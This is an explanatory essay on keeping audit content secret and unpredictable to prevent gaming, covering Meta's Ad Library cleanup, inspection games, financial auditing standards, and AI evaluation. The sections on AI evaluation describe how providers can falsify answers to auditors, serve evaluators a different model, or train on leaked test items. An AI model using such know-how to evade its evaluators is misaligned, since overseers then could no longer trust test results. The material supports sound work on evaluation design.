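# Unpredictability and secrecy of audit content as a defense against gaming

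## What an audit can hide from the party it examines

An audit is an independent examination of an organisation's records, conduct or products, carried out so that others can rely on the result. Accountants audit company books, inspectors audit kitchens and factories, and a growing number of institutes audit AI models. If the audited party knows in advance exactly what the auditor will look at, it can put those things in order and leave everything else as it was. Auditors try to prevent this by varying their procedures, sampling at random and keeping their test questions secret.

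### The Ad Library searches

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has offered a public Ad Library since 2018, where anyone can search the ads on its platforms by keyword. In 2024 Japanese regulators were using it to look for scams, from fraudulent investment schemes to fake celebrity endorsements. According to internal documents that Reuters (2025) reviewed, Meta's staff saw these searches as a "simple test" of how well the company was tackling the problem. They also knew that Japan might require Meta to verify every advertiser's identity. The company estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8 percent.

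Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find fraudulent ads in the Ad Library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted whatever looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms. Within a few months, a memo recorded fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none on the last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose verification. The ministry declined to comment, so it is unclear whether the cleaner search results were the reason. Meta later compiled keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

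*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes the episode as one in which Meta monitored the regulators' own keywords. In Reuters's slightly different account, the terms came from Japanese users of the library in general. Meta apparently did not need to know which searches came from a ministry, because officials would probably type the same terms as other users.

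Gaming means improving the result of a check without improving what the auditor wants to measure, and Meta denies that it did this. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the ads disappeared from the platforms as well as the library, and that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. The deleted ads could indeed no longer deceive anyone. But a drop in the scam ads found in the library indicates a similar drop on the platform only if the searches return a roughly fair sample of the ads. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 10,000 scam ads are running in a country and the usual searches find 300 of them. Deleting those 300 cuts the regulator's count by 100 percent but the number of scam ads by only 3 percent, and gaming accounts for the difference. Once a company uses the regulator's search terms to choose which ads to delete, the regulator can learn hardly anything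 from the count about the other 9,700.

It is unclear how large the remainder was in Japan. Stone also cited a 50 percent fall in user reports of scams over the past year. That is some evidence because it does not depend on library searches, though it is Meta's own figure. The European Commission, however, has preliminarily found Meta in breach of EU law over scam ads and says its investigation found millions of deceptive ads in the EU (Associated Press, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026). Meta rejects that finding, which does not concern the Ad Library searches.

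### Content, selection and method

The Japanese regulators could not have hidden much from Meta, because Meta operated the search tool. AI evaluators are in a similar position because they usually reach a company's model through an application programming interface (API), a software connection that the company hosts. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that the company can in principle observe everything the evaluators do there. Hiding something from an audited party therefore takes planning, and it helps to specify what must be hidden, from whom, and until when.

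An audit can hide the content of its test, which includes the prompts, questions, records, sites and expected answers. This is especially important with AI models because developers can train a model on a test without intending to. They train language models on large parts of the internet, and if that data includes the test items or close variants of them, the model may reproduce answers from its training data. Researchers call this contamination, and it spoils the test as a measure of how the model handles new problems. The usual precaution is to keep a held-out set of test items that developers don't use in the model's training or development.

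Held-out test sets differ in how well they are protected from developers. A private set is unpublished, and the evaluator runs it only where the developer of the tested model cannot read it. A semi-private set is also unpublished, but the evaluator sends it to outside companies' models through their APIs and has to trust that nobody keeps a copy. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of ARC-AGI, a standard set of abstract puzzles, whose creators tested OpenAI's o3 model on their semi-private items and kept the fully held-out ones back. Either kind of set has to stay hidden from developers for as long as the evaluator wants to reuse it, which can be years. A test of a model's skill at cyberattacks may itself contain dangerous information, so its owner also has to keep it from the public, possibly for good.

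*Selection* is the choice of which records, sites or dates the auditor examines. The auditor can hide the selection even when the audited party knows every item that could be selected. A company has all 10,000 of its invoices but does not know which 50 the auditor will pull, and a restaurant owner can read the full hygiene checklist without knowing the day of the visit. The auditor has to hide the selection only from people who could alter the selected items, and only until they no longer can, which may be only hours. If the company gets a week to find the 50 invoices after the auditor names them, it may still be able to alter them during that week.

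Godinot and colleagues work out what knowledge of the selection is worth to a cheat. Their auditor examines a model that makes yes-or-no decisions, compares the share of positive decisions in two groups of people, and fails the provider if the gap exceeds a limit. The provider leaves its real model alone and falsifies some of the answers it gives the auditor. With 400 queries, 200 from each group, one changed answer moves a group's rate by 1/200, or 0.005. A provider whose gap is 0.01 over the limit therefore needs to change two answers. In general it needs at least

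$$\lceil (|d| - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min} \rceil$$

changes, where $d$ is the true gap on the queries, $\varepsilon$ is the limit and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group. Lopsided samples make cheating cheaper still, because the smaller group is the one whose rate moves most with each change.

To catch altered answers, the auditor can plant check queries whose true answers it already knows. If the provider alters two answers in 400, 20 check queries that it cannot tell from the rest would catch the manipulation only about one time in ten, by the formula that Godinot and colleagues give. Their remedy is to make the provider answer many more queries than the auditor will read, and to hide which ones count.

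Finally, an audit can hide its *method*, meaning the procedure, the code and the scoring rule. A developer who knows the method may be able to game the audit even when every test item is secret. Bucknall and colleagues mention diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. They also give a plainer example from machine learning, in which an evaluator scores a program for detecting a kind of harmful post only by its true positive rate, the share of harmful posts it catches. A developer who knows this can get a nearly perfect score without seeing any test items by making the program flag nearly everything, but the false alarms will make the product useless.

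They add that an AI developer can game a test more easily than a carmaker can. The developer generally knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout, so it doesn't need software to detect the test. It could give the evaluator one version of a model and its customers another, and keeping the audit method secret would not prevent this.

It is less clear how long methods can stay hidden than how long content or selection can. People affected by an audit's verdict will want to know how the auditor reached it, and an evaluator whose methods nobody may inspect could be incompetent without anyone finding out. Bucknall and colleagues find this argument compelling, but they do not think it means methods must be published in full. An accreditation body could assess evaluators and vouch for their quality while the methods stay hidden from the developers being examined.

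### Unpredictability, secrecy and freshness

Unpredictability and secrecy are different, and an audit often has one without the other. Unpredictability means that the audited party cannot foresee what the auditor will check, or when or how, even if the general method is public. Secrecy means that someone withholds specified information about the audit from specified people for a specified time.

An audit sample can be unpredictable even if the auditor keeps nothing secret. For example, an auditor that has to inspect 10 of a company's 500 warehouses can publish the numbered list of warehouses and a short program that derives the sample from a number called a random seed. It announces that the seed will be Friday's winning national lottery numbers. Before the draw, even the auditor doesn't know which ten warehouses will be selected, so a bribed employee could not leak the selection. After the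 draw, anyone can run the program and get the same ten, so the inspectors need to arrive before the company has time to prepare those warehouses.

An exam board that reuses the same questions every year can keep them unpredictable only by keeping them secret. If the paper leaks once, any candidate who has it can predict every later exam, and the board may not notice. The board could publish a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden file that lets others check later that nobody altered it. This protects candidates against a board that changes the questions or the answer key afterwards, but it doesn't prevent leaks.

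An unpublished question that nobody is guarding can still be protected by its freshness. If an examiner wrote it this morning, a model whose training ended last month cannot have trained on it, and a company cannot have rehearsed it. But if the examiner writes much the same kind of question every morning, the audited party can still prepare for the type. Freshness also doesn't last. Once the evaluator sends the question through a developer's API, it exists on the developer's servers, and by the next round of training it needs guarding like any other old question.

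The searches in Japan hid very little from Meta. Officials did not announce their keywords, but the popular ones were easy to guess, and Meta could see what users typed into its Ad Library. A fresh keyword would have helped, though perhaps only once. Reuters reports that Meta also changed its systems to rerun enforcement checks on all ads that came up in new Ad Library searches, so even a keyword nobody had thought of before would trigger checks on the ads it returned. An official who repeated the search a week later would see results that the first search had helped to clean up.

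### When neither side will show its hand

In AI, both the auditor and the audited party have secrets. The audited party's most important secret is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with a copy could use to run the model. Bucknall and colleagues describe the resulting conflict in set notation. Let $P_M$ be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and $R_E$ the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. If these overlap, so that $P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset$, there is a privacy problem. Let $P_E$ be the information that the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and $R_M$ the information that the owner requires from the evaluator. If $P_E \cap R_M$ is also non-empty, the problem is mutual.

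The overlap in the second direction is less obvious, since an owner has no legitimate need to read the test. But the owner does have a legitimate interest in checking that the evaluator stays within the agreed bounds and leaks nothing, and the simplest way to check is to watch the evaluator work, which can reveal the test content.

In a privacy-preserving audit, the auditor writes a program that runs on assets the auditor never sees, and it releases only the results that both sides agreed on. Some designs use a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read. The hardware can issue an attestation, a signed report of which software the enclave is running. The most ambitious version is a double-blind evaluation, in which the developer cannot read the prompts and the evaluator cannot read the weights. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), which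 reports a live trial on a Google DeepMind model, describes the enclave as a source of low-level guarantees on which engineers still have to build the double-blind procedure.

A model owner that lets an auditor's code run next to its weights will want to know that the code does not leak the weights through the results. At least one proposed design has the owner view and approve all of the auditor's code beforehand, but reading the code also reveals much of the audit's method. It is unclear whether the content and selection of the tests can stay secret from an owner that has read the program that runs them.

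## Why random checking deters, and when announcing the test works better

An auditor who hides what will be checked hopes that the audited party will behave well everywhere because a check could come anywhere. This works only if checks are frequent enough and the consequences of a bad result are serious enough. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games. Researchers have applied these games to arms control, tax auditing, fare evasion and pollution, as von Stengel notes in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014).

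### The inspection game

Suppose a company saves an amount $g$ by neglecting one area of its work, such as fire safety in a warehouse, and pays a penalty $F$ if an auditor finds the neglect. The auditor checks the area with probability $p$. Neglect then brings the company $g - pF$ on average, against zero for doing the work properly. A company that cares only about its average result therefore complies when

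$$p \times F \ge g.$$

With $g = 1$ and $F = 10$, a 10 percent chance of a check is enough.

Suppose also that a check costs the auditor 1 and finding neglect is worth 20 to it. If the auditor always checked, the company would always comply and the auditor would be wasting its money. If it never checked, the company would always neglect the area, and the auditor would then want to start checking. No fixed choice is stable, so in equilibrium (where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour) both sides choose at random. The auditor checks 10 percent of the time, which makes the company indifferent between complying and neglecting the area. The company neglects the area 5 percent of the time, which makes the auditor indifferent between checking and not checking.

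Doubling the penalty would not reduce neglect in this game. The auditor would halve its checks to 5 percent, and the company would still neglect the area 5 percent of the time, because the rate of neglect depends only on the auditor's costs and benefits.

An auditor does better if it can commit to a policy. It announces that it will check slightly more than 10 percent of the time and uses a random device to decide when, so that it can't start skipping checks once it trusts the company. The company then always complies, because neglect would leave it worse off. Von Stengel reaches a similar result for inspections over many periods. If the inspector commits to the same random schedule he would have used without committing, the inspected party acts legally as long as any inspections remain. Von Stengel suggests using a roulette wheel whose odds others can verify. The inspected party can't commit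 in the same way, since it can hardly announce that it will break the law 5 percent of the time. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in their survey *Inspection games*, also treat announcing a policy first as a natural role for inspectors.

A limited number of visits causes a further problem if the company can count them. Von Stengel's formulas cover an inspector who can make one visit in three periods and faces a party that loses as much when caught as it would gain from a successful violation. The inspector should visit with probability 25 percent in the first period, 25 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third. The last period gets the highest probability because once the inspector has used the visit, the other side knows it can violate without being caught in the remaining periods.

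### How thinly to spread the checks

Suppose the company has 100 areas, each with $g = 1$ and $F = 10$, and the auditor can make 15 checks. If the auditor chooses the areas at random, the expected penalty for neglecting any one is 1.5, which is more than $g$, so the company keeps all 100 in order. If the auditor announces the 15 areas, the company looks after those and neglects the other 85. With only five checks, announcing works better. Random checks make the expected penalty 0.5 per area, so the company does better to neglect everything, whereas it would look after five areas if they were announced.

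This reversal is the subject of Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), which uses the policing of speeding drivers as a metaphor for school exams. Educators worry that students facing a high-stakes test will learn only what is on it, while others reply that learning something is better than learning nothing. Lazear finds that the best rule depends on how difficult learning and monitoring are. Here $g$ is the effort of learning a topic and $F$ is the benefit of knowing it if it comes up. If the exam covers 20 of 100 topics and $F = 10$, learning a topic is worth 2 on average to a student who doesn't know which topics will appear. A student with $g = 1$ will therefore study all 100, while a student with $g = 3$ will study none but would learn the 20 exam topics if the teacher named them. Lazear concludes that the examiner should announce the exact requirements to students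 who find learning hard.

In both examples, however, naming the exact items concentrates the checks more than necessary. An auditor with five checks could publish a list of 50 areas and draw five at random. Each area on the list then has a 10 percent chance of a check, which is just enough to deter gaming, so the auditor protects 50 areas instead of five. One check can protect up to $F/g$ areas this way, so naming the exact areas is the best policy only if the penalty is less than twice the gain. The auditor can publish a different list every year. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) show a related result for policing in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*. Random crackdowns, which are occasional periods of especially heavy surveillance, can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime.

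| Checks | Where the auditor places them | Chance of a check | Areas kept in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | At random among all 100 | 15% in each | 100 |
| 15 | In 15 announced areas | 100% in those 15 | 15 |
| 5 | At random among all 100 | 5% in each | 0 |
| 5 | In 5 announced areas | 100% in those 5 | 5 |
| 5 | At random among 50 announced areas | 10% in those 50 | 50 |

These figures assume that the company knows the penalty and expects to pay it. Suppose its lawyers usually get half of the fine overturned, so that $F$ is really 5. With 15 random checks, the expected fine is now only 0.75 per area and the company neglects all 100, while the 15 announced checks work as well as before. Deterrence fails everywhere at once only because the areas are identical, but thinly spread checks are generally more sensitive to a mistake about the penalty. An auditor that isn't sure of $F$ could spread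 its 15 checks over a published list of 75 areas, which would still deter neglect in those areas if the fine were halved. AI evaluators have more reason than most to be unsure, because a developer with a poor test result often loses sales and reputation instead of paying a fixed fine.

### What a random sample can detect

Random checks can be useful even when they are too rare to deter anyone. If the auditor visits five random areas and finds all five neglected, it learns that the company is probably neglecting most of the other 95. It would learn nothing about those 95 from visiting five announced areas and finding them in order.

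The chance of finding a problem is easy to calculate. If a fraction $f$ of the items is false, one random draw misses the false items with probability $1 - f$, and $n$ independent draws all miss them with probability $(1-f)^n$. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

$$1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

If 5 percent of a company's invoices are false, 59 random draws have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The total number of invoices doesn't matter, so 59 draws are enough for 10,000 invoices or for 10 million. (An auditor who never draws the same invoice twice does very slightly better.) Rare problems are much harder to find. If 0.5 percent of the invoices are false, the auditor needs 598 draws for the same assurance, and if only one invoice among 10,000 is false, 59 draws have a less than 1 percent chance of finding it. These figures also assume that the auditor recognises a false invoice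 on seeing it.

How well such a sample deters false invoices depends on how the company is penalized. Each false invoice among the 10,000 has only a 0.6 percent chance of being among the 59 checked. If the company is penalized only for the false invoices that the auditor finds, the penalty for each must be about 170 times the gain to deter it. If the company loses its licence over a single false invoice, deterrence depends on the 95 percent chance that the auditor finds at least one.

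The example with 100 areas assumed a separate penalty for each area. Suppose instead that the company pays a single penalty of 120 if the auditor finds any neglect. Five random checks, which previously deterred nothing, now deter neglect everywhere. Neglecting one area gains the company 1 and costs it 6 on average, neglecting ten gains 10 and costs about 50, and neglecting all 100 gains 100 and costs 120. An auditor who cannot impose such a penalty can do almost as well by inspecting all 100 areas whenever one of the five checks finds neglect, and charging the usual fine of 10 for each neglected area. The company could still profit from neglecting one or two areas, but it would lose by neglecting three or more.

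### Deliberately opaque incentives

The company in these examples could look after every area if it wanted to. In many jobs, though, effort is limited, and spending more on one task leaves less for another. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, ask whether an employer should then hide how it will weigh the tasks. They trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that hiding the content of civil service exams would make aptitude "of equal necessity in relation to every part".

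In Ederer and colleagues' model, an employer wants a worker to balance his effort between two tasks. The worker finds one of them easier, and only he knows which. Pay rises in a straight line with measured performance on each task. If both tasks earn the same rate, the worker puts all his effort into the easier one. Offering a choice of two contracts, each with a higher rate for one task, doesn't solve this, because a worker gains more by picking the contract that favours his easier task and doing only that task than by picking the one that rewards his harder task. They prove that no menu of transparent contracts of this kind can get both types of worker to put effort into both tasks.

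In their opaque alternative, a coin flip sets the pay rates, and the worker doesn't know the result when he chooses how to work. On heads, task 1 earns $\beta$ per unit of performance and task 2 earns only $k\beta$, where $k$ is less than 1. On tails, the rates are swapped. A worker who puts everything into one task risks earning the lower rate on all of it, so a worker who dislikes risk will split his effort.

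This works only if the worker dislikes risk. Both tasks earn the same on average, so a risk-neutral worker would do only the easier one, just as he would without the coin. In the inspection game, by contrast, random checks deter even a risk-neutral company, because complying is in its interest in each area separately. Ederer and colleagues also find that under opaque contracts the employer must pay the worker extra for the added risk. Transparent contracts do better if the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker's dislike of risk is too weak, or if the employer has little need for balance between the tasks. Opaque contracts do better when, for example, the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when he is very averse to risk and the employer can measure performance accurately.

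The comparison covers only contracts in which pay is linear in measured performance. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that if the employer could use contracts of any complexity, some transparent contract would give the worker the same incentives for less money, though it would be hard to describe and understand. It is also unclear how well the result applies to companies. A large company with many sources of income is probably less worried about one unlucky draw of the weights than an employee whose pay for the year depends on it. If so, hidden weights would do less to make the company spread its effort.

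### Hidden rules and honest applicants

The worker facing the coin flip knows the two possible pay rules. People who don't know the rule have to guess it, and a wrong guess can hurt those who deserve to pass. Researchers study this problem as part of strategic classification, where people adjust their features to get a favourable decision from an algorithm. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) uses the running example of a bank that decides on loans, where applicants change whatever they think will help, such as the number of credit cards they hold.

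For example, suppose a bank wants to lend to anyone whose credit score would be at least 650 without manipulation. Applicants can add up to 50 points by harmless tricks, so the bank sets the cut-off at 700. If the cut-off is public, everyone between 650 and 700 moves up to 700 and gets a loan, as the bank intended. Now suppose the bank keeps the cut-off secret, and applicants conclude from their friends' experiences that it is 695. Those who start between 650 and 695 raise their scores only to 695, and those between 695 and 700 do nothing. The bank rejects all of them, so a 5-point error in the guess denies loans to everyone in a 50-point range the bank wanted to lend to.

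Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in the bank's error rate the price of opacity. If $f$ is the bank's rule and $\hat f$ is the applicants' estimate of it, the price is

$$\mathrm{err}(f, \hat f) - \mathrm{err}(f, f),$$

where the second term is the error when applicants know the rule. They prove that the people whose outcome changes in this way are people whom the bank would have approved under a public rule. The price can also be negative, because a wrong guess sometimes happens to keep out applicants whom the bank should have rejected, but they give a condition under which it is always positive. In their experiments on a large set of loan requests, secrecy did the most harm to applicants with few social connections, who had fewer other people's results to learn from.

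The bank in this model also makes a mistake, because it designs its rule for applicants who know the rule and then hides it from them. It could allow for the applicants' guesses if it could predict them, but Ghalme and colleagues think it more realistic that it can't. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies a decision-maker that keeps updating its rule while people respond to a weighted average of its past rules. Hiding the current rule can again make things worse. In one result, it multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ describes how the past rules are weighted. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, that number is ten times as large.

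These results concern secrecy about the method. An auditor can avoid most of this harm by publishing the standard and hiding only which items it will check.

### Random tests of AI models

A further difficulty for AI evaluators is that they don't know everything they ought to test. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models an evaluator that knows some of the tasks that matter to society and a developer that may know others. The developer wants a high score, so if the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer trains for those and has no reason to work on anything else, even if no test item ever leaks. In the simplest alternative, the evaluator draws one task at random from a hidden collection and publishes the model's score on it. The developer then does best by maximising its average score over all the tasks it believes might come up.

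For a single round, Truong and colleagues prove that society loses at most

$$4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde\pi_E)$$

compared with the best possible model. Here $\mu$ describes how much each task matters to society, $\tilde\pi_E$ is the developer's belief about what the evaluator might test, and $B$ is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any one task. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions agree and 1 if they have nothing in common. If the developer expects the evaluator to test exactly what matters to society, the loss is zero.

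The guarantee is informative only when the distance is below a quarter, because the loss can never exceed $B$ anyway. It also depends more on the developer's beliefs than on the quality of the test. An evaluator with a narrow collection benefits if the developer thinks it is broader, but a developer that correctly guesses that the hidden test consists of English multiple-choice questions will train for those. Society's benefit in this model is an average over tasks, so a high score on one task can make up for a low score on another. That is why Truong and colleagues, unlike Ederer and colleagues, don't need the developer to be risk-averse. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an evaluator that cares about a model's weakest area, as a safety evaluator might.

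One task also makes for a very noisy score. If the evaluator draws $k$ tasks per round from a large collection, the variance of the published score is about $\sigma^2/k$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the model's scores across tasks. But in the repeated version of the model the developer sees the drawn tasks after each round, and it gradually learns what the evaluator tends to ask. After $t$ rounds it has seen $kt$ tasks, and the limit on society's loss has risen to

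$$\Delta_t \le 4B\,\frac{kt}{kt + |\mathcal F|},$$

where $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of tasks that exist. Take 400 tasks, as in the paper's simulations, and suppose that $\sigma$ is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. With four tasks per round, the published score has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the fraction in the formula reaches 9 percent after ten rounds. With 16 tasks per round the standard deviation falls to about 0.1, but the fraction reaches 29 percent. This is an upper limit on the loss and no forecast of it, and it assumes that the developer starts with an accurate view of what matters and gives it up slowly.

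The evaluator can counter the leak by continually adding tasks that it had overlooked, for example after users report failures that its tests had missed. If $\rho$ is the rate of correction, the paper's rule of thumb for the best number of tasks per round is

$$k^* = \frac{\sigma \rho |\mathcal F|}{\sqrt{\rho |\mathcal F|} - \sigma}.$$

With the numbers above and a $\rho$ of 0.1, the rule gives about three tasks per round, and the score would be far too noisy to rank models that differ by a few points. The number is so low because the rule weights a unit of variance the same as a unit of lost benefit. An evaluator that needs precise rankings would have to draw more tasks and accept a faster leak.

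Truong and colleagues tested the theory with simulated developers on tasks derived from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. They estimated eight underlying skills from the results of 48 AI systems and let the evaluator know of only four. Under random testing, a developer that knew of all eight and had enough practice tasks came close to the best result for society. Under a published test, the developer fell well short, however many tasks the evaluator published. When the test was repeated without correction, the loss grew every round, and it grew faster with more tasks per round. With correction, the loss peaked and then declined. No real developers took part, so the results show only that the theory holds for developers who behave as it assumes. The correction rate may also be hard to achieve. According to Truong and colleagues, HELM, a well-known public collection of AI benchmarks,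 added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers were producing hundreds a year.

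## What financial auditing standards require

A company's finance staff can learn what its auditors tend to check, just as an AI developer can learn what an evaluator tends to ask. The auditors return every year, follow much the same method and request documents from the same staff. Auditing standards therefore require auditors to vary what they do.

### Why fraud is harder to find than error

Auditors of financial statements look for material misstatements, which are wrong or missing figures important enough to influence people who rely on the accounts. A misstatement is fraud if it was intentional and an error otherwise. A clerk who types a wrong number doesn't know which invoices the auditor will check, so errors turn up both inside and outside the auditor's sample. But someone committing fraud can put the false figures where the auditor doesn't look.

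Managers are in the best position to do this. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its fraud standard, *AS 2401*, requires auditors to account for the risk that managers will override the company's internal controls, such as a rule that two people must approve each payment. A manager can also order employees to help, or collude with a customer who confirms a false sale. Auditors rarely authenticate the documents they receive, and the PCAOB doesn't expect them to be experts at it. The PCAOB also warns that a procedure that detects errors well may not detect fraud.

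The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets standards that many countries use. Its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) treats the risk that managers will override controls as present in every organisation, whatever the auditor thinks of the managers. It calls unpredictability in audit procedures essential, particularly where people inside the company know the usual procedures and can use that knowledge to conceal fraud.

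### HealthSouth

HealthSouth, an American chain of rehabilitation hospitals, is a well-known example. In March 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company over a fraud that had inflated its earnings by more than a billion dollars. According to the SEC's complaint, accounting staff knew that the auditors questioned additions to a site's fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, only above a certain size, so they kept the fictitious additions below it. Press reports at the time put the threshold at $5,000.

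Suppose a company wants to record $8 million of assets that don't exist, and its auditor examines every entry of $5,000 or more but no smaller ones. If the staff make 2,000 false entries of $4,000 each, the auditor will find none of them. If the company has 100,000 small entries, including the false ones, 2 percent of them are false. By the sampling formula in the previous section, 149 random draws from the small entries would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false one.

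The auditor would still have to recognise a fictitious item. According to the SEC's complaint, HealthSouth's auditors once asked about a fictitious asset, and the company's staff altered an invoice for a real purchase at another site and gave it to them as proof.

### How unpredictability became a requirement

The US requirement goes back to a review that began before the HealthSouth fraud came to light. In 1998, the Public Oversight Board, which then oversaw the accounting profession, set up the Panel on Audit Effectiveness at the request of SEC chairman Arthur Levitt, according to the *Journal of Accountancy*'s *Panel Finds Audits Are Sound, But Need Improvement* (2000). *Earnings Management and Fraud* (2000), a chapter of the panel's final report, examined recent SEC enforcement cases involving the largest audit firms or their clients. About 70 percent of the cases involved overstated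 revenue. In the most sophisticated frauds, staff adjusted the numbers until the relationships among them would look right to the auditors. Some large frauds took place at small divisions that the auditors did not visit.

The panel proposed that every audit include a "forensic-type" phase, in which auditors would presume that managers at various levels might be dishonest and should *consider* adding "a surprise or unpredictability element". Its examples included unannounced visits, second counts of stock and tests of accounts that auditors usually regard as low risk. The panel also wanted auditors to re-examine some balances they had audited in earlier years. People who committed fraud could then no longer assume they were safe once the auditors had signed off the year's accounts.

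Many commenters on the draft disliked the new phase. A committee of finance executives strongly opposed it in FEI's letter *POB Report on Audit Effectiveness*. Other critics expected many unnecessary procedures, and some thought auditors would have to spend time on insignificant matters. The last objection is partly right, because most small balances are harmless and testing them costs money. But small items can add up to a material amount, as they did at HealthSouth, and if an auditor never looks at them, a dishonest manager can hide false items there. A small random sample would deal with much of this problem at a modest cost. The Panel on Audit Effectiveness kept the recommendation and said the additional work would usually be neither a dominant part of the audit nor inconsequential.

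In 2002 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants adopted SAS 99, a standard whose paragraph 50 states that auditors "should incorporate an element of unpredictability" in the procedures they select from year to year. The panel had asked auditors only to consider doing so. On the letters page of the *Journal of Accountancy*, an accountant named Manganiello wrote that a fellow accountant, McKee, should have mentioned the requirement in his article on the standard. McKee replied that he had lacked the space, and that unpredictability had been in the professional literature for decades, in forms such as random sampling.

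Congress created the PCAOB in the same year, and the new board took over the existing standards for listed companies. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2010, the PCAOB deleted paragraph 50 and put the requirement into paragraph 5 of its *Auditing Standard 13*, later renumbered *AS 2301*. The requirement is now the third item of paragraph .05, and its wording is nearly the same as in 2002. In these standards, "should" means that an auditor who does something else has to demonstrate that the alternative achieved the standard's objective.

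### What the IAASB changed in 2025

Under paragraph 43 of the international auditing standard ISA 240 (Revised), the auditor "shall incorporate an element of unpredictability" when choosing the nature, timing and extent of procedures in response to fraud risks. All 16 members of the IAASB approved the revised standard in March 2025, and the board published it in July. It applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so it first applies to the 2027 accounts of companies that use the calendar year as their financial year.

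The old standard already required auditors to be unpredictable, as one of their overall responses to the risk that the financial statements as a whole were fraudulent. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) explains the main change to this requirement. It now has a separate heading, so that it also covers the auditor's response to risks in particular assertions, which are specific claims in the accounts, such as that the recorded stock exists. An auditor who suspects that some of a company's stock is fictitious therefore has a reason to make the stock count itself unpredictable, as well as the audit in general.

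Some commenters on the draft asked whether this was intentional, and whether auditors would need an unpredictable element for every fraud risk they identified. The IAASB confirmed that it was intentional, because unpredictability is relevant to both the overall approach and individual tests. It answered the second question indirectly, by adding guidance in paragraph A127 that the extent of unpredictability is a matter of professional judgment.

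### What auditors can vary

Auditors can vary the nature of a procedure, meaning the kind of test they use. An analytical procedure compares a figure with what the auditor would expect, such as this year's profit margin with last year's. A test of details checks individual transactions against evidence, such as delivery notes. The IAASB suggests testing details in areas where the auditors relied on analytical procedures in previous audits. This would help against the frauds in which staff adjusted the numbers until they looked right. A falsified total can produce a normal profit margin, but in a test of details the staff would also need a delivery note for any invented sale the auditor checks.

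Evidence from outside the company is harder for the company to prepare. The PCAOB suggests that auditors telephone or meet major customers as well as write to them. Auditors can also ask customers to confirm both the amount and the terms of a sale, because a customer may have a secret right to return the goods, and the company may then have recorded the revenue too early.

*Timing* is when the auditor does the work. The PCAOB suggests counting cash without warning and observing stock counts on unexpected dates. It also suggests moving stock counts to the end of the financial year, to leave less time for manipulation between the count and the date of the accounts. This conflicts with using unexpected dates, because the end of the year is the easiest date for a company to predict. An auditor could attend the year-end count and also recount some of the stock on an unexpected date.

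Auditors who work mainly around the end of the year may also miss frauds that started earlier. The Panel on Audit Effectiveness found that frauds often begin in one of the first three quarters, when auditors only review the figures rather than fully audit them. Managers may tell themselves that they are borrowing from later sales and will correct the figures by December. The IAASB therefore mentions testing transactions from earlier in the year or throughout it.

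The extent of a procedure covers how many items the auditor examines, and the auditor can also change how it selects them. The PCAOB suggests testing items with lower amounts or outside the customary selection criteria, and whole accounts that the auditor would not otherwise test. These suggestions would have helped at HealthSouth. The IAASB also suggests lowering the threshold for investigating odd results, and varying the sampling method and how the records are grouped before sampling. A random number generator is better than choosing items "haphazardly" by hand, because people who try to choose without a pattern tend to produce biased samples.

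The auditor can also run software over every record to find anomalies. The company then has no sample to guess, but it may be able to guess what the software looks for. The PCAOB publishes a list of features that fraudulent entries often have, such as round numbers, seldom-used accounts and little or no explanation. A careful fraudster can read the list, choose a less round amount such as $4,873.16 and write a convincing explanation for the entry. The auditor then has to keep the method secret or check some randomly chosen entries as well as those the software flags.

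Finally, the auditor can vary the location. Both boards recommend unannounced visits, and the PCAOB recommends changing from year to year which sites the auditor visits or what it does there. Some stock checks work even if the company expects them, because it can pass them only by having the goods. The PCAOB mentions counting stock at all locations on the same date, which prevents a company from moving the same goods from one warehouse to the next ahead of the auditor. It also suggests opening boxes and looking for goods stacked in hollow squares, which look like solid piles from outside.

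### The surprise examination of investment advisers

The SEC's custody rule for investment advisers, Rule 206(4)-2, is more specific. When an adviser has custody of clients' money or securities, an independent accountant must generally verify these assets by examination at least once each calendar year. The accountant chooses the date, gives the adviser no notice and has to make the timing "irregular from year to year". An accountant who finds a material discrepancy has one business day to tell the SEC. There are exceptions, including for many investment funds that send audited accounts to their investors.

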